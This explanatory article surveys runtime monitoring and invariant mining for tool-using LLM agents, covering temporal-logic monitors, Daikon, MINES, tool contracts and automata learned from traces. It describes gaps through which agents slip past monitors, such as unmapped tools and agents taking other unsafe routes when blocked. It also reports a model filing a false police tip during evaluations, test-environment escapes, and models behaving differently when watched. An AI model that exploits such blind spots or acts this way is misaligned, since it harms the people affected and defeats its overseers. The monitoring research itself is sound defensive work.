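# Runtime monitoring and invariant mining for LLM agents from execution traces

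## Agent traces, safety properties and monitors

Runtime monitoring, also known as runtime verification, is a software engineering technique in which one program checks another as it runs and reports any violation of a stated rule. Researchers now apply it to LLM agents, which are large language models that call tools (a database query, a payment, an email) in a loop and read the results. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) gives the usual reason, which is that the model's reasoning is too opaque for it to be practical to prove good behaviour before deployment, but a monitor can still check what the model visibly does. Invariant mining infers rules for the monitor from records of earlier runs, so that a condition that held in every recorded run becomes a candidate rule for later ones.

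On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police site. The model had been assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action by its models.

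### The agent loop and its trace

A surrounding program sends the model the conversation so far, with a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. The model answers with text for the user or with a tool call. The program executes any tool call, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model stops calling tools or the run reaches some limit.

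The trace is the recorded sequence of events in one such run. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) define the trace as the user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, and their monitors read only these. In the following invented example, reduced to its tool calls, an agent handles a customer's complaint to a shop that the headphones from order 5127 arrived broken.

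| Event | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_order | order_id = 5127 | customer C88, headphones, 60 dollars, delivered |
| 2 | verify_identity | customer_id = C88, postcode = 1090 | match = true |
| 3 | issue_refund | order_id = 5127, amount = 60 | status = done |

Many experiments use the benchmark τ-bench or its successor τ²-bench, in which an agent handles simulated customer-service cases under a written company policy.

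### What a run can violate, and when the violation shows

A specification is a precise statement of which traces are allowed. For the refund desk it might include these rules:

- every refund is above zero and at most 500 dollars;
- the agent issues no refund before it has verified the customer's identity;
- the agent eventually closes the ticket.

The limit on the refund amount is an invariant, a condition that should hold at every relevant point of every run, which here means at every refund. A program can check it by looking at one event. Checking the identity rule also requires a record of earlier events. Both are safety properties, which Roşu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, describes as properties that, once violated, can never be satisfied again. For example, if the agent looks up the order and refunds it straight away, those two events break the identity rule,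 and a verification at event 3 does not repair it.

The standard formal definition of a safety property comes from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985). Here σ is a complete run, σᵢ is its first i steps and β is any continuation. A property P is a safety property if, whenever σ violates P, there is some i such that σᵢβ violates P for every β. In other words, every violating run has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P. The "bad thing" can be almost anything, as long as it happens at an identifiable point, where a monitor can raise the alarm.

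The rule about the ticket works differently. After forty events with the ticket open, the agent may still close it at the forty-first. Alpern and Schneider call this a liveness property: every partial run has at least one continuation that satisfies it. No monitor can therefore report a violation while the run is going on, and the verdict has to wait until the agent stops. (Their theory deals with infinite runs and treats a run that stops as one that repeats its final state for ever. A ticket left open at the end then stays open for ever, so the answer comes out the same.)

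A requirement with a deadline can be a safety property. Roşu gives the example that a process must stop within 10 units of time after it starts. "The agent closes the ticket within twenty tool calls" is also a safety property, because it is violated as soon as the twentieth call leaves the ticket open. Checking this limit requires only the order of the calls, whereas checking a ten-minute limit also requires timestamps.

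Many everyday requirements combine safety and liveness. "The customer gets the refund, and only after an identity check" requires the refund to happen eventually and forbids it before the check. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. During the run, a monitor can catch violations of only the safety part. Roşu shows that there are as many safety properties as real numbers, so no formal language can express them all, since each has only countably many formulas. He also shows that some safety properties are arbitrarily hard to monitor, though the one in the refund rule is easy.

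### "Once", "since" and a monitor of one bit

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events. Its past-time version suits monitoring, because at each event a formula refers only to what has already happened. Two operators do most of the work, and Cohen and Peled (2024), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, define them in the usual way:

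- "once φ" is true at an event if φ is true there or was true at some earlier event;
- "φ since ψ" is true at an event if ψ was true there or earlier, and φ has been true at every event after that one.

"Once φ" is the special case of "since" in which the left-hand condition is always true. The identity rule then reads:

always (refund → once verified)

If a verification should lapse when the customer logs out, "since" expresses it:

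always (refund → (not logout) since verified)

It may look as though a monitor would have to store the whole trace in order to look back over it. It does not, and the reason is a small piece of algebra that Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, turned into a general method at NASA's Ames Research Center. The value of a past-time operator at one event follows from the event itself and the operator's value one event earlier:

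- once φ, now = φ now, or once φ one event ago;
- φ since ψ, now = ψ now, or both φ now and (φ since ψ) one event ago.

A monitor is a program that reads a trace event by event and reports whether it violates a specification. For the identity rule it needs a single bit, v, which stands for "once verified" and starts at 0. At each event e it does two things:

1. v ← v or verified(e)
2. if refund(e) and v = 0, report a violation

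The table runs it on an allowed trace and on a forbidden one, in which the agent pays first and checks afterwards.

| Trace | Event | v before | v after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| allowed | get_order | 0 | 0 | no violation |
| allowed | verify_identity (match = true) | 0 | 1 | no violation |
| allowed | issue_refund | 1 | 1 | no violation |
| forbidden | get_order | 0 | 0 | no violation |
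| forbidden | issue_refund | 0 | 0 | violation |
| forbidden | verify_identity (match = true) | 0 | 1 | violation stands |

In the forbidden trace, v reaches 1, but one event too late. The version with logout changes only the update, which becomes v ← verified(e) or (v and not logout(e)).

For a fixed formula, the method's running time grows in proportion to the length of the trace, and its memory use stays constant. The basic algorithm keeps two bits for each subformula, one for the present event and one for the previous event. Havelund and Roşu point out that it is enough to carry over one bit per temporal operator from one event to the next.

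A monitor that stores only one bit can also miss violations. If the agent verifies customer C88 and then refunds an order that belongs to customer C91, the bit is already 1 and the monitor raises no alert, although whoever wrote the rule surely meant that the agent should verify the person who gets the money. Fixing this requires a separate bit for each customer, and the number of customers isn't known in advance. Such rules need a more expressive language, such as metric first-order temporal logic, which adds variables and time limits.

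### From raw calls to symbols

The words "verified" and "refund" appear in the formula but not in the trace, which records tool names, arguments and results. The event mapping is the function that translates trace entries into the formula's terms. Whoever writes it has to make choices that matter more than they seem to.

Suppose verify_identity returns match = false and the agent issues the refund anyway. If the mapping uses only the tool's name, it counts the failed check as a verification and sets v to 1, so the monitor allows the refund. If it also reads the result, v stays at 0 and the monitor fires, even though the trace and the formula are the same. Similarly, if the shop adds a tool named issue_store_credit and nobody extends the mapping, the monitor ignores the new tool, and the agent can issue credit to unverified customers without triggering an alarm.

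Kekatos and colleagues ran monitors over recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, two collections of attacks on tool-using agents, and mapped tools to classes of action by keyword. One STAC run has four calls: search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The mapping discards the first two, which only read data, and classifies the others as "approval" and "destructive action". The run therefore satisfies the rule that a destructive action needs an earlier approval, but only because of the name confirm_for_deletion.

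The first mapping used the keyword "ack" to catch acknowledgements, but this also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. It also wrongly counted some functions that only look things up as approvals or financial actions. Correcting these mistakes, without changing the formulas, raised the share of successful AgentDojo attacks that the monitor flagged from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs that it flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

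The team then measured how much such choices matter. The keywords put 47 of 54 tool names in exactly the class that the team had assigned by hand. When the team repeated the AgentDojo replay under four different mappings, the flagged share of successful attacks ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and the flagged share of harmless runs from 26.0% to 43.9%. A false alarm rate published for a set of formulas therefore depends partly on the keyword list used to classify the tools.

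### Offline checking, online detection and enforcement

The same monitor can be used for offline checking, online detection or enforcement. Offline checking reads a stored trace after the run ends, which helps with audits and research but is too late to prevent anything. Online detection reads each event as it occurs and alerts someone when the monitor fires. Enforcement blocks, changes or delays an action when the monitor fires. The update rule need not change between these uses. Havelund and Roşu, for example, note that their generated monitors can take events from a file or one by one from the running program.

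*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, separates systems that observe and report a violation from systems that intervene, because the source papers commonly call both "runtime monitoring". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes both kinds. Automated monitors searched transcripts of past internal evaluations for escapes from the test environment. A live classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape that environment, and when it flags one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

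To block a call, a monitor must judge it before seeing its result, which an offline checker doesn't have to do. The monitor can still enforce the identity rule, because the refund call itself is the violation and the verification result is already in the trace. But a violation of a rule like "no tool result may contain another customer's address" can be detected only after the lookup has run, so the monitor can at most keep the result from the model.

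Enforcement also changes the agent's later actions. An agent whose refund call fails will try something else, perhaps the verification it skipped or the store-credit tool, and replaying old traces cannot show which. Kekatos and colleagues therefore report how often their rules fire on recorded runs but do not estimate how many attacks a live blocker would stop. The two figures can differ widely. Dantas and colleagues cite an experiment on τ-bench in which enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from one study, and Dantas and colleagues call for independent replication in their survey.

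### Counting hits and false alarms

To evaluate a monitor, researchers run it on traces that already carry a label, harmful or harmless, and count. The figures below are invented.

| | Monitor fires | Monitor stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Harmless runs | 16 | 144 | 160 |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful runs on which the monitor fires, here 32/40 = 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 32/48 = 67%. The false alarm rate is 16/160 = 10%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a monitor cannot get a good F1 by firing on every run.

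Precision and F1 depend on how common harmful runs are in the test set, and test sets usually contain a far higher share of them than ordinary use does. On 10,000 runs of which 100 are harmful, the same monitor, with its 80% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate, would catch 80 harmful runs and raise 990 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 67% to about 7%, and its F1 to 0.14. Comparing two published F1 scores therefore requires first checking the share of harmful runs in each test set.

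Some monitors output a score, such as an estimated probability of trouble, and the user chooses the threshold for an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rates such a monitor over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. If two harmful runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. AUROC does not depend on how common harmful runs are, but a high value does not guarantee that any single threshold will have a tolerable false alarm rate.

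The labels may also be unreliable. If the agent pays an honest customer before verifying her identity, the run violates the identity rule but harms nobody. A table like the one above counts the monitor's alert as a false alarm, even though the monitor correctly detected a violation of the specification.

### Why agents are hard to monitor

Agent logs may lack timestamps. Kekatos and colleagues found no real ones in any of the three agent-safety benchmarks they examined. Where several agents work without a shared clock, events may be only partially ordered, meaning that some pairs have no defined order. Arguments and histories are also unbounded, because an agent can pass any text or amount to a tool and can keep calling tools indefinitely. A monitor therefore has to store a growing table or use an abstraction that maps unboundedly many concrete states to a finite set of symbolic ones. Finally,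 nobody has written down every rule an agent should follow, and it isn't safe to leave that task to a language model. Dantas and colleagues, who call specification the bottleneck of the field, cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

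## Daikon: likely invariants from recorded values

Daikon is the best-known tool for invariant mining. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) presented it as an aid for programmers changing code without knowing its unwritten assumptions. Daikon reports likely invariants, which are conditions that held in every recorded run and may hold in general. The method needs only a table of values, so it can be applied to tool calls as well as program variables.

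### From ten refunds to a list of rules

Daikon first instruments a program by adding code that records the values of variables whenever the program reaches a chosen point, usually the start or end of a procedure. An agent's trace already contains such values, so each call to issue_refund can serve as one of these points. The table shows ten invented refunds by the shop's agent. The order total and the delivery date come from an earlier get_order result in the same run.

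| Record | Order total | Refund | Days since delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 3 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 9 |
| 3 | 45 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 12 |
| 5 | 310 | 150 | 6 |
| 6 | 200 | 200 | 2 |
| 7 | 95 | 95 | 21 |
| 8 | 240 | 200 | 5 |
| 9 | 35 | 35 | 14 |
| 10 | 150 | 75 | 8 |

Next, Daikon generates candidates from templates, which are formulas with blanks, such as x ≤ y or y = ax + b. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues count 75 kinds in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (2007). Daikon fills each template with every variable, pair or triple that fits, and at first treats every resulting candidate as true. It takes any constants from the data. For "refund = a × total + b", records 1 and 2 give a = 1 and b = 0.

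Daikon then goes through the records and drops a candidate as soon as one record contradicts it. Most candidates fail early, and Daikon saves computation by never checking them again.

| Candidate | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| refund < total | record 1 refutes it (60 and 60) |
| refund = 1 × total + 0 | record 3 refutes it (20 and 45) |
| refund is a multiple of 10 | record 7 refutes it (95) |
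| refund ≤ total | survives |
| refund ≤ 200 | survives |
| refund is a multiple of 5 | survives |
| days since delivery < refund | survives |

Only "refund ≤ total" is a rule the shop would want. The limit of 200 appears only because no customer in these ten runs got a larger refund. The shop's policy allows refunds of up to 500 dollars, so if a customer later returns a faulty camera that cost 340 dollars, the agent rightly refunds the full price, but a monitor that uses the mined rules raises a false alarm. Daikon could not have found the real limit of 500 from this table, because it sets limits at the largest and smallest recorded values.

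### The chance test

With only ten records, a candidate invariant may hold by chance. For each candidate that holds, Daikon therefore computes the probability that random values would satisfy it in every record, and reports it only if this probability is below a limit set by the user. If a random refund has an even chance of staying within the order total, all ten do so with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024, or about 0.001. This is below the limit of 0.01 that Ernst and colleagues used in 2001, so Daikon would report the invariant at that setting.

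Other templates need far more data. If a field has 100 equally likely values, including zero, the probability that zero never appears in s records is (1 − 1/100)ˢ. This probability is still 0.90 after ten records and falls below 0.01 only after 459, so Daikon does not report "never zero" until then.

Daikon uses the distribution of the values to decide whether to report an upper or lower limit. It reports a maximum if the values near it are about as frequent as a uniform distribution would predict, or if the maximum itself is much more frequent than expected, as though something had cut off the larger values. Three of the ten refunds are for exactly 200 dollars, perhaps because the shop's most popular headphones cost that much. A test of this kind could therefore report 200 dollars as the maximum, even though the limit is accidental.

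"Refund is a multiple of 5" passes even more easily, because ten random whole numbers would all be multiples of 5 with a probability of about one in ten million. The pattern is no coincidence, but it comes from the shop's round prices, not from rules about what the agent may do. Ernst and colleagues likewise warn that the probability limit is for deciding whether an invariant is worth reporting and does not measure confidence that it is correct for all inputs.

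The more candidates Daikon checks, the more will hold by chance. If 1,000 meaningless relations each have a 50% chance of holding on any one record, about one will survive ten records. Daikon may check millions of candidates, and for real use Ernst and colleagues recommend limiting the probability of a chance result to well below 0.01.

Finally, Daikon removes any invariant implied by another on the list. For example, it drops "days since delivery ≤ refund" if the list already includes "days since delivery < refund". Ernst and colleagues reported in 2007 that this and related shortcuts reduce the number of invariants Daikon has to check by 99%. Daikon can also use information about which variables belong together, which would stop it from comparing days with dollars.

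### What 300 clean runs show

The chance test checks whether a pattern is a coincidence, but anyone using a mined rule in a monitor also needs to know how often harmless runs will break it. If a share p of harmless runs break the rule, the probability that 300 independent harmless runs contain no violation is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 0.049 when p is 1% and lower when p is higher. A clean set of 300 runs therefore bounds the violation rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. For n clean runs, the bound is approximately 3/n, though the exact formula is better when n is small. With ten clean runs, the violation rate could still be as high as 26%.

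This bound applies only to false alarms, because the detection rate can't be measured on a set of harmless runs. At 10,000 cases a day, even a 1% false alarm rate means 100 false alarms a day from a single rule.

The calculation also assumes that someone fixed the rule before looking at the 300 runs, but Daikon selects rules because those runs satisfy them. If it started with 1,000 candidates, a bound that covers all the surviving rules at once rises from 1% to about 3.2%. The simple remedy is to mine rules on one set of runs and count violations on another. It is harder to get independent runs. Repeating the same ten scripted tasks until there are 300 runs provides much less evidence than runs with 300 separate customers.

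### Separating the customers in one trace

So far, every record has concerned one refund. Rules about several calls are harder to mine when an agent serves two customers at once and their events alternate in the trace. *Mining Parametric Specifications* (Lee, Chen and Roşu, 2011) solves this with parametric trace slicing, which splits a trace by the objects involved before mining starts. In this invented trace, the objects are customers and orders.

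| Event | Call | Slice for C88 and order 5127 | Slice for C91 and order 6040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | verify_identity (C88) | yes | no |
| 2 | get_order (5127, C88) | yes | no |
| 3 | verify_identity (C91) | no | yes |
| 4 | get_order (6040, C91) | no | yes |
| 5 | issue_refund (6040) | no | yes |
| 6 | issue_refund (5127) | yes | no |

Each event e comes with a binding θ′, which assigns objects to some of the parameters (here, customer and order). The slice for a binding θ keeps e if θ′ ⊑ θ, meaning that θ assigns the same object to every parameter that θ′ assigns. Event 1 has no order, but its customer matches, so it belongs in the slice for order 5127. The slice then keeps only the names of the calls. Both slices are verify_identity, get_order, issue_refund, so any ordinary miner can treat them as two examples of the same procedure, whereas in the raw trace it would have found two refunds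 in a row.

No slice pairs C88 with order 6040, because Lee and colleagues combine bindings only when they share an object, and no event connects these two. The result of get_order links a customer to an order by including the customer's number, so an event mapping that read only the arguments would lose that link. Slicing also gives the one-bit identity monitor a separate bit for each customer.

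The drawback is the number of slices, which can reach about (n/m)ᵐ for a trace of n events and m + 1 parameters. With 1,000 events and three parameters, that is 250,000 slices. The team's tool jMiner still processed traces from real Java programs totaling about 100 million events. From the unit tests of four packages of the Java library OpenJDK 6, it derived 51,271 groups of methods that might obey a joint rule, and a filter reduced these to 498. The recorded programs contained matching interactions for 230 of these groups, and jMiner mined a specification for each. One specification forbids a program from continuing to step through a list after changing the list's contents.

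### Templates for order

Daikon's procedure also works for the order of events, with temporal formulas as templates. Two useful templates are "a only after b", written always (a → once b), and "every a has a later b". An agent with 20 tools has 380 ordered pairs of different tools, so each template yields 380 candidates. The procedure then drops any candidate that a trace contradicts.

On the two slices above, three candidates of the first kind survive: a refund only after a verification, a refund only after an order lookup, and an order lookup only after a verification. The third reflects only the order in which the agent worked, and one harmless run that starts with the lookup refutes it. "Every a has a later b" is a liveness property, so a miner can test it on finished traces, but a monitor cannot use it during a run.

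Such templates use only the names of events and ignore the values. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Beyond the Bools*, mine both together. Their method first works out how the values change. For each variable and time step, it asks a solver for a function that explains the change, then merges steps that one function can explain. From 0 → 1, 1 → 2 and 2 → 3, the solver finds x + 1. The trace becomes a sequence of statements such as "x increases by 1" or "the player's position equals the goal's", and a standard miner looks for short temporal formulas that successful runs satisfy and failed runs violate. (Daikon, by contrast, gets no failed runs.)

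One test uses FrozenLake, a small game in which a player must cross a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. From two successful and two failed runs, the miner correctly inferred that the player must eventually reach the goal. It also inferred a safety rule that the player must never move up. This rule fit all four runs, but a controller built from the two rules moved the player straight down into a hole.

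With that failure added to the data, the miner produced a rule that covered only two of the three holes, and the next controller fell into the third. After one more failure, the miner produced the correct rule. On randomly varied boards, 12 successful and 12 failed runs were enough to win all 50 test games, while the best of three imitation-learning methods won 42 after 1,000 samples. The rule transferred because it compares the player's position with the holes' positions instead of listing specific squares. Correcting a rule this way requires failures, which are harmless in a game but would lose money if the agent were issuing refunds.

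### A language model proposes and logs reject

Daikon can find an invariant only if its templates can express it and the recorded values show it. *MINES* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the templates with a language model and adds information from outside the log. It deals with attacks on web applications, which receive requests with a name and arguments, much as tools receive calls from an agent.

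A double refund in a train-ticket system shows why the log is not enough. In normal use, a customer queries an order and then requests a refund. An attacker queries once and requests the refund twice. WebNorm, an earlier tool that learns rules from log entries, inferred that every refund needs an earlier query for the same order, and the attack satisfies this rule. The second refund is wrong because the order's status in the database has changed from "paid" to "cancelled".

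MINES builds its rules in several steps:

1. It turns the description of each request type into a table, alongside the application's database tables and a table of session data such as the user's identity.
2. A language model, mainly GPT-4o, proposes links between these tables, for instance that the order number in a refund request refers to a row in the table of orders.
3. For each set of linked tables, the model writes candidate invariants as Python code, such as "the order's status is paid".
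4. MINES runs the code on normal logs. If a candidate fails there, the model gets the error and can revise or withdraw it, and after a fixed number of attempts MINES discards it.

Like refutation in Daikon, the last step in MINES removes rules that the logs contradict. This step is badly needed, because before it the proposed rules raised alarms on 19.7% of the 168,799 normal log entries from the train-ticket system and 89.2% of the 40,654 from NiceFish, the other test application. Afterwards, both rates were zero, but this was almost guaranteed because MINES had used the same logs to reject rules.

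The separate test set is better evidence. On it, MINES had 100% precision on both applications, with recall of 94.8% on the train-ticket system and 91.7% on NiceFish. (A comparison of language models in the same paper lists 83.3% for GPT-4o on NiceFish.) WebNorm also had 100% precision, but its recall was lower, at 70.4% and 75.0% respectively. The harmless part of the train-ticket test has about 400 windows of 20 log entries each. If these windows were independent, having no false alarms would put an upper bound of about 0.75% per window on the false alarm rate. But automated scripts generated them, so the evidence is weaker than that.

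Much of the gain comes from information outside the log. Recall on the train-ticket system fell to 78.0% without the session data and to 82.0% without the links to the database. The method also relies on meaningful names, and recall dropped to 84% when Zhang and colleagues shortened them to single letters. One attack that MINES missed set the seat class to 5, although only 0 and 1 are valid. Daikon could have proposed this rule from the logs alone, because it has a template for variables that take only a few values. This suggests that the two approaches would complement each other.

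MINES checks the logs some time after the requests, by which time the attacker already has the money. Blocking a second refund would require looking up the order's status before the call runs.

### What a tool needs and what it changes

*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) applies the idea to agents' tools. A tool's contract lists its preconditions (what must be available before the call), its effects (what is available afterwards), a risk label and optionally a cost. Describing actions by their preconditions and effects comes from classical planning. A filter uses the contracts to show the agent only tools that it can use now and that bring it closer to the goal.

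A language model writes each contract from the tool's name, description, input format and documentation, and from traces that record the state before and after a call. The traces matter because documentation is often vague about results. For example, several models inferred from the written material that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needs the identifier of a specific event. Comparing the states before and after the call shows that this identifier has become available.

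The test used 100 synthetic tools. Contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation alone led the filter to show the correct next tool at 84.1% of 283 decision steps, and at 7.8% it showed no tool at all. With traces, it showed the correct tool every time. Babu and Iyer then had four models carry out 102 tasks with contracts based on both documentation and traces:

| Tools shown to the agent | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
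|---|---|---|
| all 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| filtered by hand-written contracts | 99.0% | 2,532 |
| filtered by learned contracts | 98.0% | 2,528 |

These results probably overstate performance. Most of the traces came from correct solutions to the benchmark's tasks, and the decision steps in the filter test also follow correct solutions, so the perfect score there is weak evidence about unfamiliar workflows. Preconditions are also harder than effects to infer from successful traces. If a customer number was present before every recorded refund, the tool may need it, or it may just always have been there. Only a call without it would show whether the tool needs it.

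The risk labels, the part most closely related to safety, were the least accurate. They were right only 63% to 67% of the time on average when the models worked from names, descriptions, formats or documentation. A contract can correctly list an order number as the input to issue_refund and a refund as its result without specifying whether a particular customer should get one. Babu and Iyer want people to review the contracts of tools that send, delete or share things.

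### When the records mislead

All these methods treat recorded behavior as correct behavior. If an agent habitually issues refunds before verifying, a miner will infer that verification comes only after a refund, and the monitor will then flag the one run in which the agent verifies first. More data makes this worse, because each additional bad run adds support for the bad rule.

Unsafe runs can also remove a good rule. One 90-dollar refund on a 60-dollar order would refute "refund ≤ total". Ernst and colleagues saw a similar case when they gave Daikon's output to two programmers who were extending a text-replacement program. The programmers expected one variable always to be less than another, but Daikon reported only that it was less than or equal. When they looked up the cases of equality, they found calls in which the program wrote past the end of a 100-element array, an error that a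 suite of 5,542 tests had not detected. Daikon had weakened the rule to fit the faulty runs, and the programmers found the error only because they knew what the rule should have been. A miner that tolerates a few exceptions would keep the stronger rule, but it might also keep rules that have legitimate exceptions.

Harmless runs alone are not enough to determine how broadly a rule should apply. This problem has a precise counterpart in the theory of learning languages from positive examples. Labeling runs as safe or unsafe helps, but someone has to do it.

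Even correct labels help little if the recorded situations differ from those the agent will meet. In an early test, Ernst and colleagues ran a program that sums a list on random lists of 7 to 13 numbers, and Daikon reported that the length is always between 7 and 13. It no longer reported this invariant when the lists varied more in length. Kouteili and colleagues found that the same problem led to lost games in CliffWalking, where the player has to walk around a cliff. With rules mined from boards with a cliff one square high, the player won only 34% of games on boards of varying size and cliff height. Increasing the number of examples of each kind from 4 to 20 did not change this figure. With rules mined from 4 examples of each kind on varied boards, the player won every game.

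Testing may itself change a language model's behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If so, the 300-run bound would hold only for monitored test runs. A team can partly check for this by applying the mined rules to a sample of runs from real use and comparing how often they flag runs there and in testing. If the rate is clearly higher in real use, the test runs were a poor sample, but someone still has to read the flagged runs to learn whether the customers or the agent had changed.

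## Finite automata extracted from agent traces

A template such as "a refund only after a verification" covers two tools at a time, whereas a finite automaton can describe the order of all the steps in a run. It has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads each event, and rejects a trace if its current state has no transition for the next event. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) build such automata from agents' recorded runs and use them to predict the next step, predict failure and monitor running agents. Their data contains only runs that happened, and a theorem from 1967 limits what anyone can learn from such data.

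### Gold's theorem

In formal language theory, a language is any set of sequences, so the set of all traces an agent might produce is a language. E. Mark Gold studied a learner that receives sequences from an unknown language, in any order, with every sequence appearing at least once. After each sequence, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class.

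Suppose an agent looks up an order at least once and then issues a refund. Let Lₙ be the language that allows at most n lookups, and L∞ the language that allows any number. Gold's theorem implies that no learner can learn a class that contains L∞ and every Lₙ. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains the proof, which constructs a series of examples that defeats any given learner:

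1. Supply the sequences of L₁ over and over until the learner settles on L₁, then those of L₂ until it settles on L₂, and so on.
2. If the learner never settles on some Lₙ, keep supplying the sequences of that Lₙ for ever. The learner has then failed to learn Lₙ.
3. If it settles on each Lₙ in turn, it eventually receives every sequence in L∞ but changes its guess infinitely often. It has then failed to learn L∞.

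Suppose no recorded run has more than three lookups. A miner can either forbid a fourth or allow any number. If it forbids a fourth, a later harmless run with four lookups can show that the rule is too strict. But if it allows any number and the real limit is three, no correctly recorded run will contradict the rule. One run marked as forbidden would settle the matter, but ordinary logs have no such marks. Cho and colleagues note that failed runs can't serve as forbidden examples, because they are examples of the agent's behavior just as successful runs are.

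Finite automata can describe L∞ and every Lₙ, so the class of all languages they can describe is not learnable from such examples. Johnson stresses that the theorem is about classes, not about any single language, however complex. The learner therefore needs a narrower class, such as the strictly k-local languages. *Symbolic Planning and Control Using Game Theory and Grammatical Inference* (2012) defines each of these languages by a list of permitted pieces, each k symbols long. A sequence belongs to the language if all its pieces are on the list.

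For any fixed k, a learner can list the pieces it has seen. *Learning Unions of k-Testable Languages* (2018) proves that this works for a closely related class, because the list can only grow and the number of possible pieces is finite. With 24 symbols and k = 2, there are at most 600 pairs, including those that begin with a start marker. The automaton of Cho and colleagues is essentially the case k = 2. It avoids Gold's problem by excluding any rule that depends on more than the previous step.

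### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Most methods start from a prefix tree, which has one node for every distinct beginning of a recorded trace, and then merge nodes. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) explains that RPNI merges two nodes if the resulting automaton remains consistent with the given examples. RPNI relies on negative examples to rule out bad merges. k-Tails merges nodes that have the same continuations of up to k steps. Alergia compares how often each continuation occurs and, according to *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (2025), merges nodes that are statistically similar. k-Tails and Alergia can work without negative examples, but *Learning Concise Models from Long Execution Traces* (2020) warns that methods based on k-Tails then risk accepting too many sequences.

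Cho and colleagues use a simpler criterion. Their event mapping first turns each message into an activity, which is usually the name of the tool called. For agents that act by writing commands, it is the type of the first command, such as "search" or "edit". Messages that fit no rule get a label such as "assistant text". The construction then has three steps:

1. Build the prefix tree of all the activity sequences.
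2. Merge all nodes that have the same last activity, and add up how often each transition occurred.
3. Drop every transition that occurred exactly once in the whole collection, unless it is the only way out of its state.

Suppose two runs of a coding agent both consist of user, search, edit, search, execute. Their prefix tree is a single branch:

| Node | Sequence so far | State after merging |
|---|---|---|
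| 0 | none | start |
| 1 | user | user |
| 2 | user, search | search |
| 3 | user, search, edit | edit |
| 4 | user, search, edit, search | search |
| 5 | user, search, edit, search, execute | execute |

Nodes 2 and 4 become one state. The transition from search to edit leaves this state and the transition from edit to search returns to it, which creates a loop. The automaton now accepts runs with any number of edits. It also accepts user, search, execute, which has no edit at all and which neither run contained. It rejects user, search, edit, execute because no run went directly from edit to execute. (With only one recorded run, every transition would have a count of one, and the third step could break the loop.)

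Every node except the root has exactly one last activity, so the merged automaton has one state per activity plus a start state. It is also deterministic, meaning no state has two transitions for the same activity, because every transition labeled "edit", for example, leads to the edit state.

This makes some of the reported results less surprising. Across twelve public datasets, the automata have 7 to 43 states only because the event mapping produces 6 to 42 activities. The number of states was identical across five random splits of the data, as it must be whenever each split contains every activity. Cho and colleagues set the number of states in a hidden Markov model, a statistical model with unobserved states, to match their automata, then cite it as independent confirmation of the structure on three datasets.

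### How many traces it takes

The automaton is complete once every transition that the agent can make has appeared in the data. Suppose that there are r such transitions, that the traces are independent and that each transition occurs in at least a share p of them. The probability that a particular transition is missing from all N traces is at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which is no more than e⁻ᴺᵖ. The probability that at least one of the r transitions is missing is therefore at most r × e⁻ᴺᵖ. Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for N gives

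N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

The automaton for SWE-agent, a dataset of 2,000 runs by a coding agent, has 51 transitions. With p = 1% and δ = 5%, the bound is 100 × ln(51/0.05), or about 693 traces. For a single transition, it would be about 300, which matches the earlier bound for clean runs.

The bound guarantees only that each transition appears at least once, but the filter usually drops transitions that appear only once. Requiring each transition to occur in at least two traces raises the number of traces needed from 693 to about 920. In the team's measurements, dependence between traces also raised this number by about 11% on average.

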